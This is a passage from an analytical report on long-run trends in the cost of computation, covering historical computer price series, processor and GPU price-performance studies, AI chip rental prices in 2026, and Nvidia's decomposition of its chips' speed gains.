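| 1975–85 | 19% | 10.7 | Transistors, microprocessors |
| 1985–95 | 52% | 3.1 | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 3.8 | Microprocessors |

A statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. An operation on the calculators of the 1920s and 1930s cost perhaps a tenth as much as one done by a skilled clerk. The cost began to fall fast with the first electronic computers, twenty years before Moore published his forecast in 1965.

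Nordhaus left the timing and cause of the slow decade as an open question. When he compared the typical machines of each decade instead of fitting a trend line, the slowdown appeared in the 1960s and 1970s. The acceleration after 1985 is much clearer. The next tenfold fall in cost took about three years, whereas the trend of the previous ten years implied almost eleven.

Other records show a similar pattern. The computer scientist Jim Gray, in *What Next?* (1999), found that performance per dollar doubled every seven years before transistors, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after that. *Snowmass 2013 Computing Frontier Storage and Data Management* (2013) used particle physicists' records of their purchases and found that the processing power experiments got for $1 million doubled about every 1.3 years over three decades. It added that the data did not rule out a marked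 slowdown from about 2010.

Nordhaus's prices fall much faster than official ones. He found that computing power became 44% cheaper each year between 1990 and 2002, while the official index for personal computers fell by about 25% a year between 1990 and 2004. One reason is that much of a computer's price is for parts that don't compute. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. This may also partly explain why, as Byrne and colleagues noticed, computer prices had not fallen as fast as their processor prices.

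### After clock speeds stopped rising

Nordhaus's series ends just as processor clock speeds stopped rising every year. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends his approach by matching the launch prices of processors with their scores on the SPEC benchmarks, the industry's standard tests. SPEC has replaced its test programs several times, so Coyle and Hampton linked the versions using computers that had been tested on more than one. For example, a Cisco server scored 83 on a 2006 test and 9.86 on its 2017 successor, which gives the conversion rate between the two.

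SPEC publishes a "speed" score, which measures how quickly a computer finishes one task, and a "rate" score, which measures how many tasks it completes in a given time. Extra cores raise the rate score much more than the speed score. Coyle and Hampton express their rates of decline in base-10 logarithms but label them as percentages. Their average of "1.4%" a year for 2015 to 2022 is therefore a fall of about 3% a year. The table shows the converted figures.

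| Benchmark | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integer programs, many at once | 44% | 22% | 11% |
| Floating-point programs, many at once | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| Integer programs, one task | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| Floating-point programs, one task | 30% | 17% | Rose 15% |
| Average | 36% | 19% | 3% |

The average for the last period depends heavily on the one series that rose. Without that series, the average fall is about 9% a year. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and other heavy users may have raised the price of chips with good floating-point performance, and that shortages after 2020 pushed it up further.

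Coyle and Hampton's working paper concludes that the decline in the cost of an operation slowed in the mid-2010s and not before. The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing*, gives the date as 2010. Neither date fits the working paper's results very well, because the average yearly fall roughly halves after 2005, and the change is statistically significant on three of the four benchmarks. Coyle and Hampton chose 2005 and 2015 as the break years in advance, so their method cannot show exactly when the slowdown began.

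The data have weaknesses too. Companies mostly submit servers to SPEC, so the results may not describe laptops or phones. The prices come from websites that collect them from online shops or volunteers, and Coyle and Hampton took the average where the sites disagreed.

Many firms now rent computing from cloud providers. Hampton (2023), in *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle*, reports that cloud prices, adjusted for faster hardware, were less than a tenth of what they had been a decade earlier. They fell by an average of at least 21% a year, faster than the processors' average over the same period. But the steepest drop in the UK prices she and Coyle used came around late 2013, when new competitors entered the market. Rental prices can fall because providers accept smaller margins, which can only shrink so far.

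When Coyle and Hampton include graphics chips, the cost of computing falls by between 4% and 17% a year from 2015 to 2022. The range is wide because the result depends on what share of the world's computing these chips did, which nobody had measured and which therefore has to be assumed.

### Tenfold in four years, or in twelve?

Forecasters of AI have often taken their figures from AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop. Its *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares four earlier datasets and concludes that computing had become ten times cheaper roughly every four years over the previous 25 years. Since the 1940s, each tenfold fall in cost had taken about five years for instructions and 7.7 years for floating-point operations.

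Two of the four datasets are not independent, because an early draft of Nordhaus's study and a 2014 series by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber both drew heavily on Moravec's data. The third source was a Wikipedia table with only two entries from before 1990. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying to confirm the table's 2015 price and failed. That price was less than a tenth of any the group could find on sale. The measured rate also depends on which operation is counted. For the fourth dataset, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used one collection of computers for both measures and found a tenfold gain every 5.6 years in instructions per dollar but every 7.7 years in floating-point operations per dollar.

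Two years later, AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) checked whether the four-year pace still held, using graphics chips, which by then offered the cheapest operations. In a list of launch prices and peak speeds, mostly from Wikipedia, the cost of an operation on the best chips fell tenfold every 10 to 16 years. AI Impacts also recovered old rankings from Passmark, a website that runs its own benchmark and collects retail prices. It followed a chip near the top of each ranking, ignoring the very cheapest because they were often errors. On this measure the tenfold fall took 12 years.

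Grace (2017), who wrote up the result for AI Impacts, called the data "a real mess". Sellers quoted FLOP/s without explaining how they had measured it, and results from two versions of one benchmark, Geekbench, could differ by a factor of five. Such errors matter little in a long-run series that covers ten or fifteen factors of ten, but over six years they can hide all the progress. The researchers kept getting unbelievable results and then looking for the mistake, and they worried that this method tends to miss mistakes that produce believable results.

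AI Impacts returned to the question with more data in *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), which draws on 38,138 retail prices for 352 graphics chips. The next table compares its results with others from the same years. A "multiply-add" is a multiplication and an addition done in one step, and most of the arithmetic in a neural network consists of these.

| Hardware | Measure of performance | Price | Period | Years for a tenfold fall |
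|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | SPEC, many integer tasks | Launch | 2005–15 | 9 |
| Processors | SPEC, one integer task | Launch | 2005–15 | 16 |
| Graphics chips | Passmark benchmark | Retail | 2011–17 | 12 |
| Graphics chips | Peak, 32-bit numbers | Launch | 2011–19 | 13.5 |
| Graphics chips | Peak, 32-bit numbers | Retail | 2011–20 | 17 |
| Graphics chips | Peak, 16-bit numbers | Retail | 2015–20 | 10 |
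| Graphics chips | Peak, 16-bit multiply-adds | Retail | 2015–20 | 4.5 |
| Amazon cloud server | Same rented machine | Three-year rental | 2015–17 | 9 |

Using retail prices instead of launch prices adds three and a half years, bringing the figure to 17 years. This is partly because the best retail price per operation was already lower than the best launch price in early 2011, when the series starts. Cryptocurrency miners pushed up retail prices in 2017, but ending the series in 2016 shortens the figure by only a year, to 16.

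The number format makes a far bigger difference. The same shops and much the same chips give 17 years for 32-bit numbers and 4.5 for 16-bit multiply-adds. AI Impacts suspected that the faster figure was partly a one-off, as manufacturers gave more of each chip to short formats. The opposite happened to 64-bit numbers, where the group's 2017 data show no progress in price-performance over five years. (Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* questions the 4.5-year trend because it rests on about nine data points. Its own sample of 470 graphics chips gives a tenfold gain in 8.2 years for 32-bit numbers.)

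Using peak speeds adds another uncertainty. AI Impacts assumed that real programs achieve a roughly constant share of peak speed, in which case peak and actual speeds would show the same trend. If that share fell over time, the cost of useful work fell more slowly than the table shows.

The slowdown also appears when the metric stays the same, so changing metrics don't fully explain it. On SPEC's integer tests, the time for cost to fall tenfold rose from 4 years in 2000–05 to 9 in 2005–15 when running many tasks, and from 9 to 16 when running a single task. The choice between these tests changes the figure about as much as the slowdown did. Comparing the 4-year figure for many tasks with the 16-year figure for a single task would therefore make the slowdown look about twice as severe as it was.

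### Does the trend outlive each technology?

Some writers, most famously Ray Kurzweil, expect computing to keep getting cheaper after silicon chips stop improving, because the trend has already continued through several technologies. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil describes Moore's law as the fifth "paradigm" of computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and transistors. He argues that each time one paradigm reached its limits, another replaced it.

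In Nordhaus's data, the cost of an operation fell 36% a year in the decade after 1945, when computers ran on vacuum tubes and nobody had made an integrated circuit. Rapid progress therefore does not require shrinking silicon components. More generally, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites evidence that a whole field of technology tends to improve exponentially over the long run, even when individual products level off.

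The cost of an operation fell at an uneven rate as new technologies arrived. The move from clerks to mechanical and then electromechanical calculators brought little improvement in almost a century. After the Second World War, the decade of slowest decline came while microprocessors were spreading, and the fastest came after 1985, when the basic technology did not change. Nordhaus remarks that thirty years of extraordinary gains came from refining one design, the stored-program computer built around descendants of Intel's first microprocessor.

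The years since 2005 test more directly whether a new source of progress replaces one that ends. Kurzweil calculated that computing power doubled every 12 months because the number of transistors on a chip and their speed both doubled every two years. The gains in speed ended around 2004, and nothing fully replaced them on ordinary processors, where the yearly fall in the cost of computing slowed from 36% to 19%. Graphics chips made up some of the difference for work that suits them. They are also made of silicon transistors, so their success shows what a different design can add but is little evidence of what happens when silicon itself stops improving.

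In earlier transitions, the new computing technology went on sale before the old one left the market. In Nordhaus's data, transistor computers first appear in 1956, and the last vacuum-tube machines appear in 1961. Microprocessors first appear in 1971, and the last of the older transistor machines appear in 1979. Buyers could compare the old and new technologies and switch when the new one became cheaper. In 2026, no rival to the silicon transistor sells in volume for general arithmetic.

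## How fast is the cost of an operation falling on AI chips?

A dollar spent on buying AI chips gets roughly 30% to 50% more operations per second each year. The hardware cost of an operation therefore falls by about 23% to 33% a year, more than twice as fast as on ordinary processors since 2015. Memory improves much more slowly per dollar, and renting a chip became more expensive in early 2026.

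### The measurements

Operations per dollar doubled every 2.46 years across the 470 graphics chips in Epoch AI's 2022 study. For the 26 chips that researchers had used to train well-known machine-learning systems, the doubling time was 2.07 years. With so few chips, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference could be due to chance. Epoch AI suspected that the faster rate came from laboratories starting to buy better chips. It considered any doubling time below two years or above three implausible.

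Three newer estimates focus on the chips that AI companies buy. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) analyses 102 data-centre GPUs that Nvidia released between 2007 and 2025. *To Store or To Regenerate?* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits a trend to Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate when regenerating an image would become cheaper than storing it. Epoch AI published a series in 2026 that weights each chip by its sales.

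The table converts all the results into growth in performance per dollar. FP32 and FP16 are the 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point formats.

| Sample | Years | What a dollar buys | Price used | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI 2022, 470 GPUs | 2006–21 | FP32 operations | From two older datasets | 33% | 2.46 |
| Same, 26 machine-learning GPUs | 2006–21 | FP32 operations | Same | 40% | 2.07 |
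| Same, best value each month | 2006–21 | FP32 operations | Same | 26% | 2.95 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia datacenter GPUs | 2007–25 | FP16 operations | Launch, not adjusted for inflation | 40.8% | 2.0 |
| Same | 2007–25 | FP32 operations | Same | 31.3% | 2.5 |
| Same | 2007–25 | Memory size | Same | 9.0% | 8.0 |
| Same | 2007–25 | Memory bandwidth | Same | 7.8% | 9.2 |
| Zheng and colleagues, datacenter GPUs | 2016–24 | FP16 operations | Epoch AI's price data | 43% | 1.9 |
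| Same | 2016–24 | Operations in the shortest format | Same | 69% | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI 2026, 24 AI chips weighted by sales | 2023–25 | Bit-operations | Purchase, in 2025 dollars | 49% | 1.7 |

Speed per chip grew faster than speed per dollar because chips also became more expensive. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, FP16 speed per chip grew 62% a year, while launch prices rose 14.8% a year.

### One flat stretch and one jump

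For each quarter, Epoch AI's 2026 series divides the combined performance of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, when most of the money went on Nvidia's H100, whose price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $28,000 in 2024. Nvidia then began shipping its next generation, Blackwell. The Blackwell chips GB200 and GB300 offer 1.8 and 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100 at its 2025 price of $26,000, and by the last quarter of 2025 they accounted for almost four-fifths of spending. Chips bought in 2025 averaged 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024.

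The 49% rate comes from a single trend line fitted through both periods. Its 90% confidence interval, 36% to 66%, reflects how far the twelve quarterly figures scatter around that line. The interval can't show how soon another jump will follow, because the data include little more than one change of chip generation. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives a 2.5-fold gain in 2.75 years, or about 40% a year.

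A longer comparison, over nine years, gives some support to the higher rate. After adjusting for inflation, the GB300 has about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's 2016 P100, which is also a gain of 49% a year. This result depends heavily on the choice of chips.

### Bit-operations

The AI chips in the series don't all work best in the same number format, so Epoch AI multiplies each chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number. A chip that performs 100 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 1,600 trillion bit-operations a second, and so does one that performs 200 trillion 8-bit operations. Halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed and leaves its score unchanged, so most of the gain from shorter numbers doesn't count as progress in price-performance.

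The GB300 is an exception. Del Sozzo and colleagues list its GPU, the B300, at 4,500 trillion eight-bit operations a second and 14,000 trillion four-bit ones. Speed more than triples when the number of bits halves, so bit-operations a second rise from 36,000 trillion at eight bits to 56,000 trillion at four. Epoch AI puts the GB300 at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, a ratio that fits only the four-bit figure.

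Scoring the GB300 at eight bits instead of four would shrink its advantage over the H100 from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.5, and would lower the fitted growth rate from 49% to about 40% a year. A buyer whose programs can't use four-bit numbers should expect growth closer to 40%.

### Margins and the price of in-house chips

In the series, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as many bit-operations per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers 4.4 times as many, partly because Epoch AI prices each chip at what its main owner pays. Nvidia's customers pay a market price that includes Nvidia's profit, while Google and Amazon design their own chips and are counted as paying only their manufacturing partners, whose margins are usually lower than Nvidia's.

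Nvidia's margin is large enough to explain most of the gap. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, so Nvidia's products sold for about four times what they cost to supply. That figure covers the whole company, but data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue, according to Nvidia's results. If Google and Amazon sold their chips at four times the procurement cost, the TPU v6e would offer about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, and Trainium2 about 1.1 times. This comparison is rough because the procurement cost already includes one supplier's margin.

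The two chips have hardly affected the average so far. In the last quarter of 2025 they accounted for 5% of the spending in the series and 11% of the performance. But their influence could grow. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. If that continues, the sales-weighted average will rise even if no individual chip becomes cheaper. Google has also begun selling TPUs to outside customers, who presumably pay more than Google does.

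Forecasts also depend on margins. If competition cut Nvidia's gross margin to 50% and its costs stayed the same, its prices would halve. That would equal 1.7 years of progress at 49% growth a year, but it could happen only once. There is little sign yet of such a fall in margin. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) lists the company's gross margin forecast for the following quarter as 71% to 72%.

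### Why the estimates differ

The largest differences in the rate of decline come from the number format. Zheng and colleagues find that the price of a given FP16 speed fell by 30% a year. When they rated every chip in the shortest format it supports, the price fell by 41% a year, because each new format lowers the price of an operation further. A forecaster who extends the 41% rate assumes that chips will keep moving to shorter formats.

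The estimated rate of decline also depends on the year the data starts. Nvidia's GPUs had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use 32-bit speeds for earlier chips. Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and tensor cores, which are units built for matrix arithmetic, in 2017. Together they raised 16-bit speed about tenfold, and any trend line that starts before 2016 includes that jump.

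Zheng and colleagues put the cost of the V100 of 2017, the first chip with tensor cores, at $92 per trillion FP16 operations a second, and that of the B200 of 2024 at about $18. That is a fall of 21% a year, well below the 30% they fitted. Their fitted rate is probably higher because their data start with the P100, which had no tensor cores.

Researchers also disagree about which arithmetic units to compare. Earlier work by Epoch AI measured tensor cores separately from a chip's ordinary units and found that performance per dollar grew 30% a year in both FP16 and FP32. Del Sozzo and colleagues combined both kinds of unit in one series, because they compete for space on the chip, and always used the faster kind. They found growth of 41% a year for FP16 and 31% for FP32. These rates rise to 50% and 40% with the doubled speeds that Nvidia quotes for "sparse" data, in which at least two of every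 four values are zero, but not every program can use those speeds.

Del Sozzo and colleagues also describe a study by the economist Martin Baily and others that ignored tensor cores and also covered laptop and desktop GPUs. It found that the cost of an FP32 operation fell by about 24% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured growth of 31.3% for FP32, which implies the same fall, and 40.8% for FP16, which implies a fall of 29%.

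The choice between top chips and all chips has a smaller effect, but studies define "top" differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the fastest GPU of each year. The FP16 speed of these GPUs grew 69% a year and their price 23%, so their performance per dollar grew about 38% a year, slightly less than for the full range. In 2022, Epoch AI chose the GPUs with the most operations per dollar in each month, and their performance per dollar grew 26% a year.

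Adjusting for inflation adds a few percentage points to the estimates. Epoch AI's sales-weighted rate is 49% in constant dollars and 45% without the adjustment. Consumer prices rose about 2.5% a year between 2007 and 2025, so Del Sozzo and colleagues' 40.8% would be about 44% after inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses consumer prices because no index exists for the goods and services that AI companies buy, and consumer prices at least show what else the money could have bought.

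Prices are the weakest part of all these datasets. Nvidia usually doesn't announce official prices for its best datacenter GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues had to exclude about a third of their GPUs from the per-dollar results. Epoch AI estimated prices from reported deals and executives' statements, and used one fixed price for each chip except the H100.

### Arithmetic and memory

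An arithmetic unit can work only as fast as memory supplies it with numbers. Memory bandwidth, the amount of data a chip can read or write each second, has grown much more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the ratio of FP16 speed to bandwidth rose by 32.5% a year. The P100 could perform about 26 operations for every byte it read from memory, while the B200, with a bandwidth of about 8 terabytes a second, can perform about 280.

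Whether memory speed limits a program depends on how often the program reuses each number it reads. When a language model writes text for a single user, the chip has to read all the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word. It performs about two operations with each two-byte (16-bit) parameter, or about one per byte, so the B200's arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. Companies reduce this idle time by serving hundreds of users at once, so that the chip uses each parameter many times per read. Training a model also reuses numbers heavily.

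Stacked high-bandwidth memory has improved bandwidth more than it has improved bandwidth per dollar. Its bandwidth has grown about 27% a year since 2016, roughly twice as fast as that of ordinary graphics memory. But GPUs that use it are also more expensive, so bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year across all the chips.

At that rate, the cost of moving data takes about 31 years to fall tenfold, while the cost of an FP16 operation takes less than seven. Suppose a job costs $100, with $50 for time limited by arithmetic and $50 for time limited by memory. After ten years at these rates, the arithmetic part costs $1.60, 31 times less than before, but the memory part still costs $23.60, so the whole job is only four times cheaper.

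Shorter numbers ease both limits. A four-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so the same bandwidth carries four times as many. Bandwidth figures in bytes therefore understate progress for programs that can switch to shorter numbers. The savings end once a program uses the shortest numbers that work for it.

### From purchase price to dollars per operation

Zheng and colleagues give a price of $40,000 for a B200 and a peak speed of 2,250 trillion FP16 operations a second. Over four years of continuous use at peak speed, the chip could perform 2.84 × 10²³ operations, so its price comes to 14 cents per 10¹⁸ operations. If programs achieve 40% of the peak, as in the hypothetical example at the start, the cost rises to 35 cents.

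The 40% is an assumption, and the actual share varies widely with the program, the software and the network between chips. Even an ideal program could not hold the peak for long. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia calculates that peak from a boosted clock speed that soon pushes the chip past its power limit.

The next cost is electricity. At 40% of peak speed, 10¹⁸ operations take about 18.5 minutes, and a chip that draws 1,000 watts uses 0.31 kilowatt-hours in that time. Zheng and colleagues add 40% to that for cooling and power delivery and assume a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, so the electricity costs about 3.5 cents.

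The chip also needs a server, network equipment and a building. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder, as saying in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* equates 100 megawatts with about 48,000 GB300 GPUs, so a gigawatt would power about 480,000, at roughly $104,000 each. The table rounds this to $100,000 for the B200.

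| Costs included | Dollars per 10¹⁸ FP16 operations |
|---|---|
| Chip, at peak speed | 0.14 |
| Chip, at 40% of peak | 0.35 |
| Chip and electricity | 0.39 |
| Chip, server, network, building and electricity | 0.91 |

The last row somewhat overstates the cost of the building, which will last longer than four years, but leaves out interest, repairs and staff. For programs that can use shorter numbers, an eight-bit operation costs about half as much as the table shows, and a four-bit operation about a quarter.

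In this example the chip accounts for less than 40% of the full cost, so doubling its performance per dollar lowers the total more if the chip gets faster than if it gets cheaper. If a new chip is twice as fast at the same price and power, every item in the calculation halves, and the total falls from 91 cents to 46. If Nvidia instead sells the old chip at half price, the total falls only to 74 cents. Most of the past gains in performance per dollar came from faster chips, which also spread the cost of servers and buildings over more operations.

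Electricity makes up only 4% of the total. Its share may shrink further if past trends continue, because operations per watt have grown faster than operations per dollar.

### Rental prices in 2026

Many AI companies rent their chips, and their costs don't always follow purchase prices. An H100 running at 40% of its peak takes about 42 minutes to perform 10¹⁸ FP16 operations. The next table uses that rate to convert several rental prices into costs per operation. The prices come from different kinds of contract, so only rows with the same measure are directly comparable.

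| Date | Measure | Dollars per hour | Dollars per 10¹⁸ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Spot contracts | 6.62 | 4.65 |
| February 2026 | Spot contracts | 2.83 | 1.99 |
| October 2025 | One-year contracts | 1.70 | 1.19 |
| March 2026 | One-year contracts | 2.35 | 1.65 |
| October 2026 | Completed transactions | 2.74 | 1.92 |
| October 2026 | Advertised prices, median | 3.53 | 2.48 |

The spot prices IntuitionLabs reported fell by about a third a year, which made operations cheaper for renters without any change in the chip. The price of one-year contracts then rose 38% in five months. SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers for its index, attributes the rise to demand from AI agents, image and video generation, and freely available models. Memory shortages pushed prices up further. Server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, so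 some cloud companies delayed new data centres, which left fewer chips to rent.

The shortage also disrupted the usual fall in the value of old chips. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, so the cost of an operation had not fallen for them. Before late 2025, most people in the market had expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down sharply.

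Renters who could switch to newer chips sometimes paid much less per operation. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast at FP16 arithmetic as the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. According to the investor Tunguz, the hourly premium for renting a B200 over an H200 shrank to 28 cents in November 2025. It later widened to $1.80.

Prices at any one time also vary with the seller and the contract. The two October 2026 prices in the table, both from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), differ by 79 cents for the same chip. Cape Fear Advisors find an even wider range for whole data centres. Contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million per megawatt each year, while five-year contracts bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. At 480 GPUs per megawatt, that is about $9.50 per GPU-hour for the short contracts and $2.30 to $4.40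 for the long ones.

By late 2026 the market showed signs of turning again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply after years in which customers bought almost every chip Nvidia could deliver.

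## Where did the gains of AI chips come from, and can they be repeated?

Nvidia's fastest AI chip of 2024 can perform about 5,000 times as many operations a second as its counterpart of 2012. On a logarithmic scale, better transistors supplied only about 13% of that gain. Most of the rest came from specialising the design for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The two most important changes were using numbers with fewer bits and adding instructions that process whole matrices, and neither can deliver gains of that size again.

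### Dally's decomposition

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has explained the gains in a series of talks. His baseline is the K20X of 2012, which performed 3.94 trillion 32-bit operations a second. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) compares it with the H100 of 2022, which reaches 4,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a thousandfold gain in ten years. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) adds the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second, a gain of about 5,000-fold in twelve years. Both newer figures assume sparse data. Dally divides each gain into factors that multiply to roughly the total.

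| Source of gain | Ten years, to the H100 | Twelve years, to the B200 | Share of the twelve-year gain (log scale) | Equivalent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 | 41% | 33% |
| Matrix instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% | 23% |
| Better transistors | 2.5 | 3 | 13% | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% | 6% |
| A second die | – | 2 | 8% | 6% |
| All together | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% | 103% |

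Because the factors multiply, their logarithms add. Better transistors therefore account for ln 3 ÷ ln 4,800, or 13%, of the total gain on a log scale. In the ten-year version, their share is ln 2.5 ÷ ln 1,000, also 13%. With better transistors alone, the chip's speed would have doubled about every seven and a half years instead of every year.

The transistor factor is small partly because Dally (2026) measures it by performance per watt, as he explained in a talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. He would have expected a sevenfold gain from the node names, 28 and 4 nanometres, but the spacing of the metal wires shrank slightly less than threefold.

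General scaling has a much larger role when measured by transistor count. The K20X had about 7 billion transistors and the B200 has 208 billion, so each of the B200's two dies holds about 15 times as many as the K20X. Designers needed those extra transistors to build the specialised units. Dally's slides list a 1,250-fold gain in energy efficiency, a quarter of the gain in speed, which implies that the chip draws about four times as much power. The second die accounts for only a doubling.

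### Why shorter numbers are cheaper

To multiply two binary numbers, a circuit multiplies every bit of one by every bit of the other and adds up the results, as in long multiplication, so the work grows with the square of the numbers' length. In floating-point formats, this applies only to the significant digits, because the circuit adds the exponents. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits and a 16-bit number has 11, so a 32-bit multiplication takes 576 one-bit products, about 4.8 times as many as the 121 in a 16-bit multiplication.

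Measured areas are very close to this ratio. Dally's slides list the area and energy of basic operations in an older, 45-nanometre process. The energy figures come from Mark Horowitz of Stanford.

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit integer multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
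| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| 32-bit floating-point addition | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory | 5 | – |
| Reading 32 bits from DRAM | 640 | – |

The 32-bit floating-point multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the 16-bit one, and a full 32-bit multiply-add takes four times the area and three times the energy of a 16-bit one. But moving a number takes more energy than multiplying it, and the energy needed to move it falls only in proportion to its length. This helps explain why, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, halving the length of the numbers usually doubles a chip's speed instead of quadrupling it.

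Dally counts a factor of four for the step from 32 bits to 16, another four for the step to 8, and two for the step to 4. If each step counted as a doubling, shorter numbers would account for a factor of 8 instead of 32, and for 25% of the total gain instead of 41%. The remaining factor of four would be credited to whatever let Nvidia fit more arithmetic units on a chip, including better transistors. The exact shares therefore depend partly on how the gains are attributed.

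Shorter numbers are also less precise. A four-bit number has only 16 possible values, so Nvidia's four-bit format, NVFP4, relies on two techniques to place them well. The first gives every group of 16 numbers its own scale factor, so that groups of small numbers can use a finer scale than groups of large ones. The second, clipping, cuts off outliers at a limit. Most values in a neural network lie near zero, so if the scale stretched to include the few outliers, most of the 16 values would rarely be used. Clipping introduces some error but makes the steps between the remaining values smaller. Dally says the best choice of limit makes four bits almost as accurate as six.

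### Matrix instructions

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch the numbers. On a GPU this takes about 30 picojoules, by Dally's figures for a 45-nanometre process, while a 16-bit multiply-add takes only 1.5. The K20X therefore spent most of its energy on these steps. Nvidia responded by doing more arithmetic with each instruction. In 2017 it introduced tensor cores, which use a single instruction to multiply two four-by-four matrices and add the result to a third, a total of 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

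| Instruction | Operations | Energy for the arithmetic (picojoules) | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiply-adds at once | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Four-by-four matrices | 128 | 110 | 1.1 |

The last column adds the 30 picojoules of overhead and divides by the number of operations. The energy per operation falls by a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 in Dally's decomposition. Ordinary processors have far more overhead. In an example from Dally's slides, one uses 250 picojoules to carry out an instruction for a 16-bit addition, but the addition itself takes only 0.032. This difference in overhead is the main reason a chip designed for matrices can be so much more efficient than a general-purpose one.

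### Sparsity, dies and transistors

Many of the weights in a trained neural network are close to zero, and removing them barely changes the results. But if the zeros fall in random places, the hardware uses so much energy tracking them that it saves little. Dally (2022), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, called getting a real energy saving from sparsity "surprisingly difficult" and described the gains from two of his group's experimental chips as marginal.

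Nvidia got around this by making the pattern regular. Developers keep at most two non-zero weights in every group of four and retrain the network so that the remaining weights make up for the missing ones. The chip stores only those two weights and their positions, which it uses to select the matching inputs, so it does half the multiplications. The doubled speed on the data sheet applies only to networks prepared in this way.

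The B200's second die is the least impressive factor. Nvidia's dies had already reached the maximum size that lithography allows, so it joined two. This makes the chip faster but doesn't lower the cost of an operation. Dally concedes that "we kind of cheated a little bit" and puts the true gain at 2,500-fold.

Better transistors help real programs less than they help peak speed. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, estimates what a large AI chip would gain from a move from a 12-nanometre process to a 3-nanometre one. In the best case, *Defying Moore* finds, the chip would do arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because it would have 6.7 times as many units, each about 2.2 times as fast. Memory bandwidth, however, doesn't depend on the process. If a language model spends 64% of its time on arithmetic, 26% waiting for bandwidth and 10% on other delays, which speed up 2.6-fold,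 the overall gain is

*1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 ÷ 1 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9*

The article tested the model on two Nvidia chips, the V100 and the A100. The model predicted that the A100 would be 2.3 times as fast as the V100 on BERT, a language model, and the measured figure was 2.1. Real chips gain more than 2.9-fold because designers can also add faster memory, but that extra gain doesn't come from smaller transistors.

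### Huang's law and its critics

Nvidia's figures are the basis of "Huang's law", named after Jensen Huang. Merritt writes in *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post, that the magazine IEEE Spectrum coined the name and a Wall Street Journal column popularised it. Like Moore's law, it has no single rate. Dally's 2023 talk gives a thousandfold gain in ten years, or 100% a year. At a trade show in 2024, Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year, from 19 trillion 16-bit operations a second on the P100 to 20,000 trillion sparse 4-bit operations a second on the B200.

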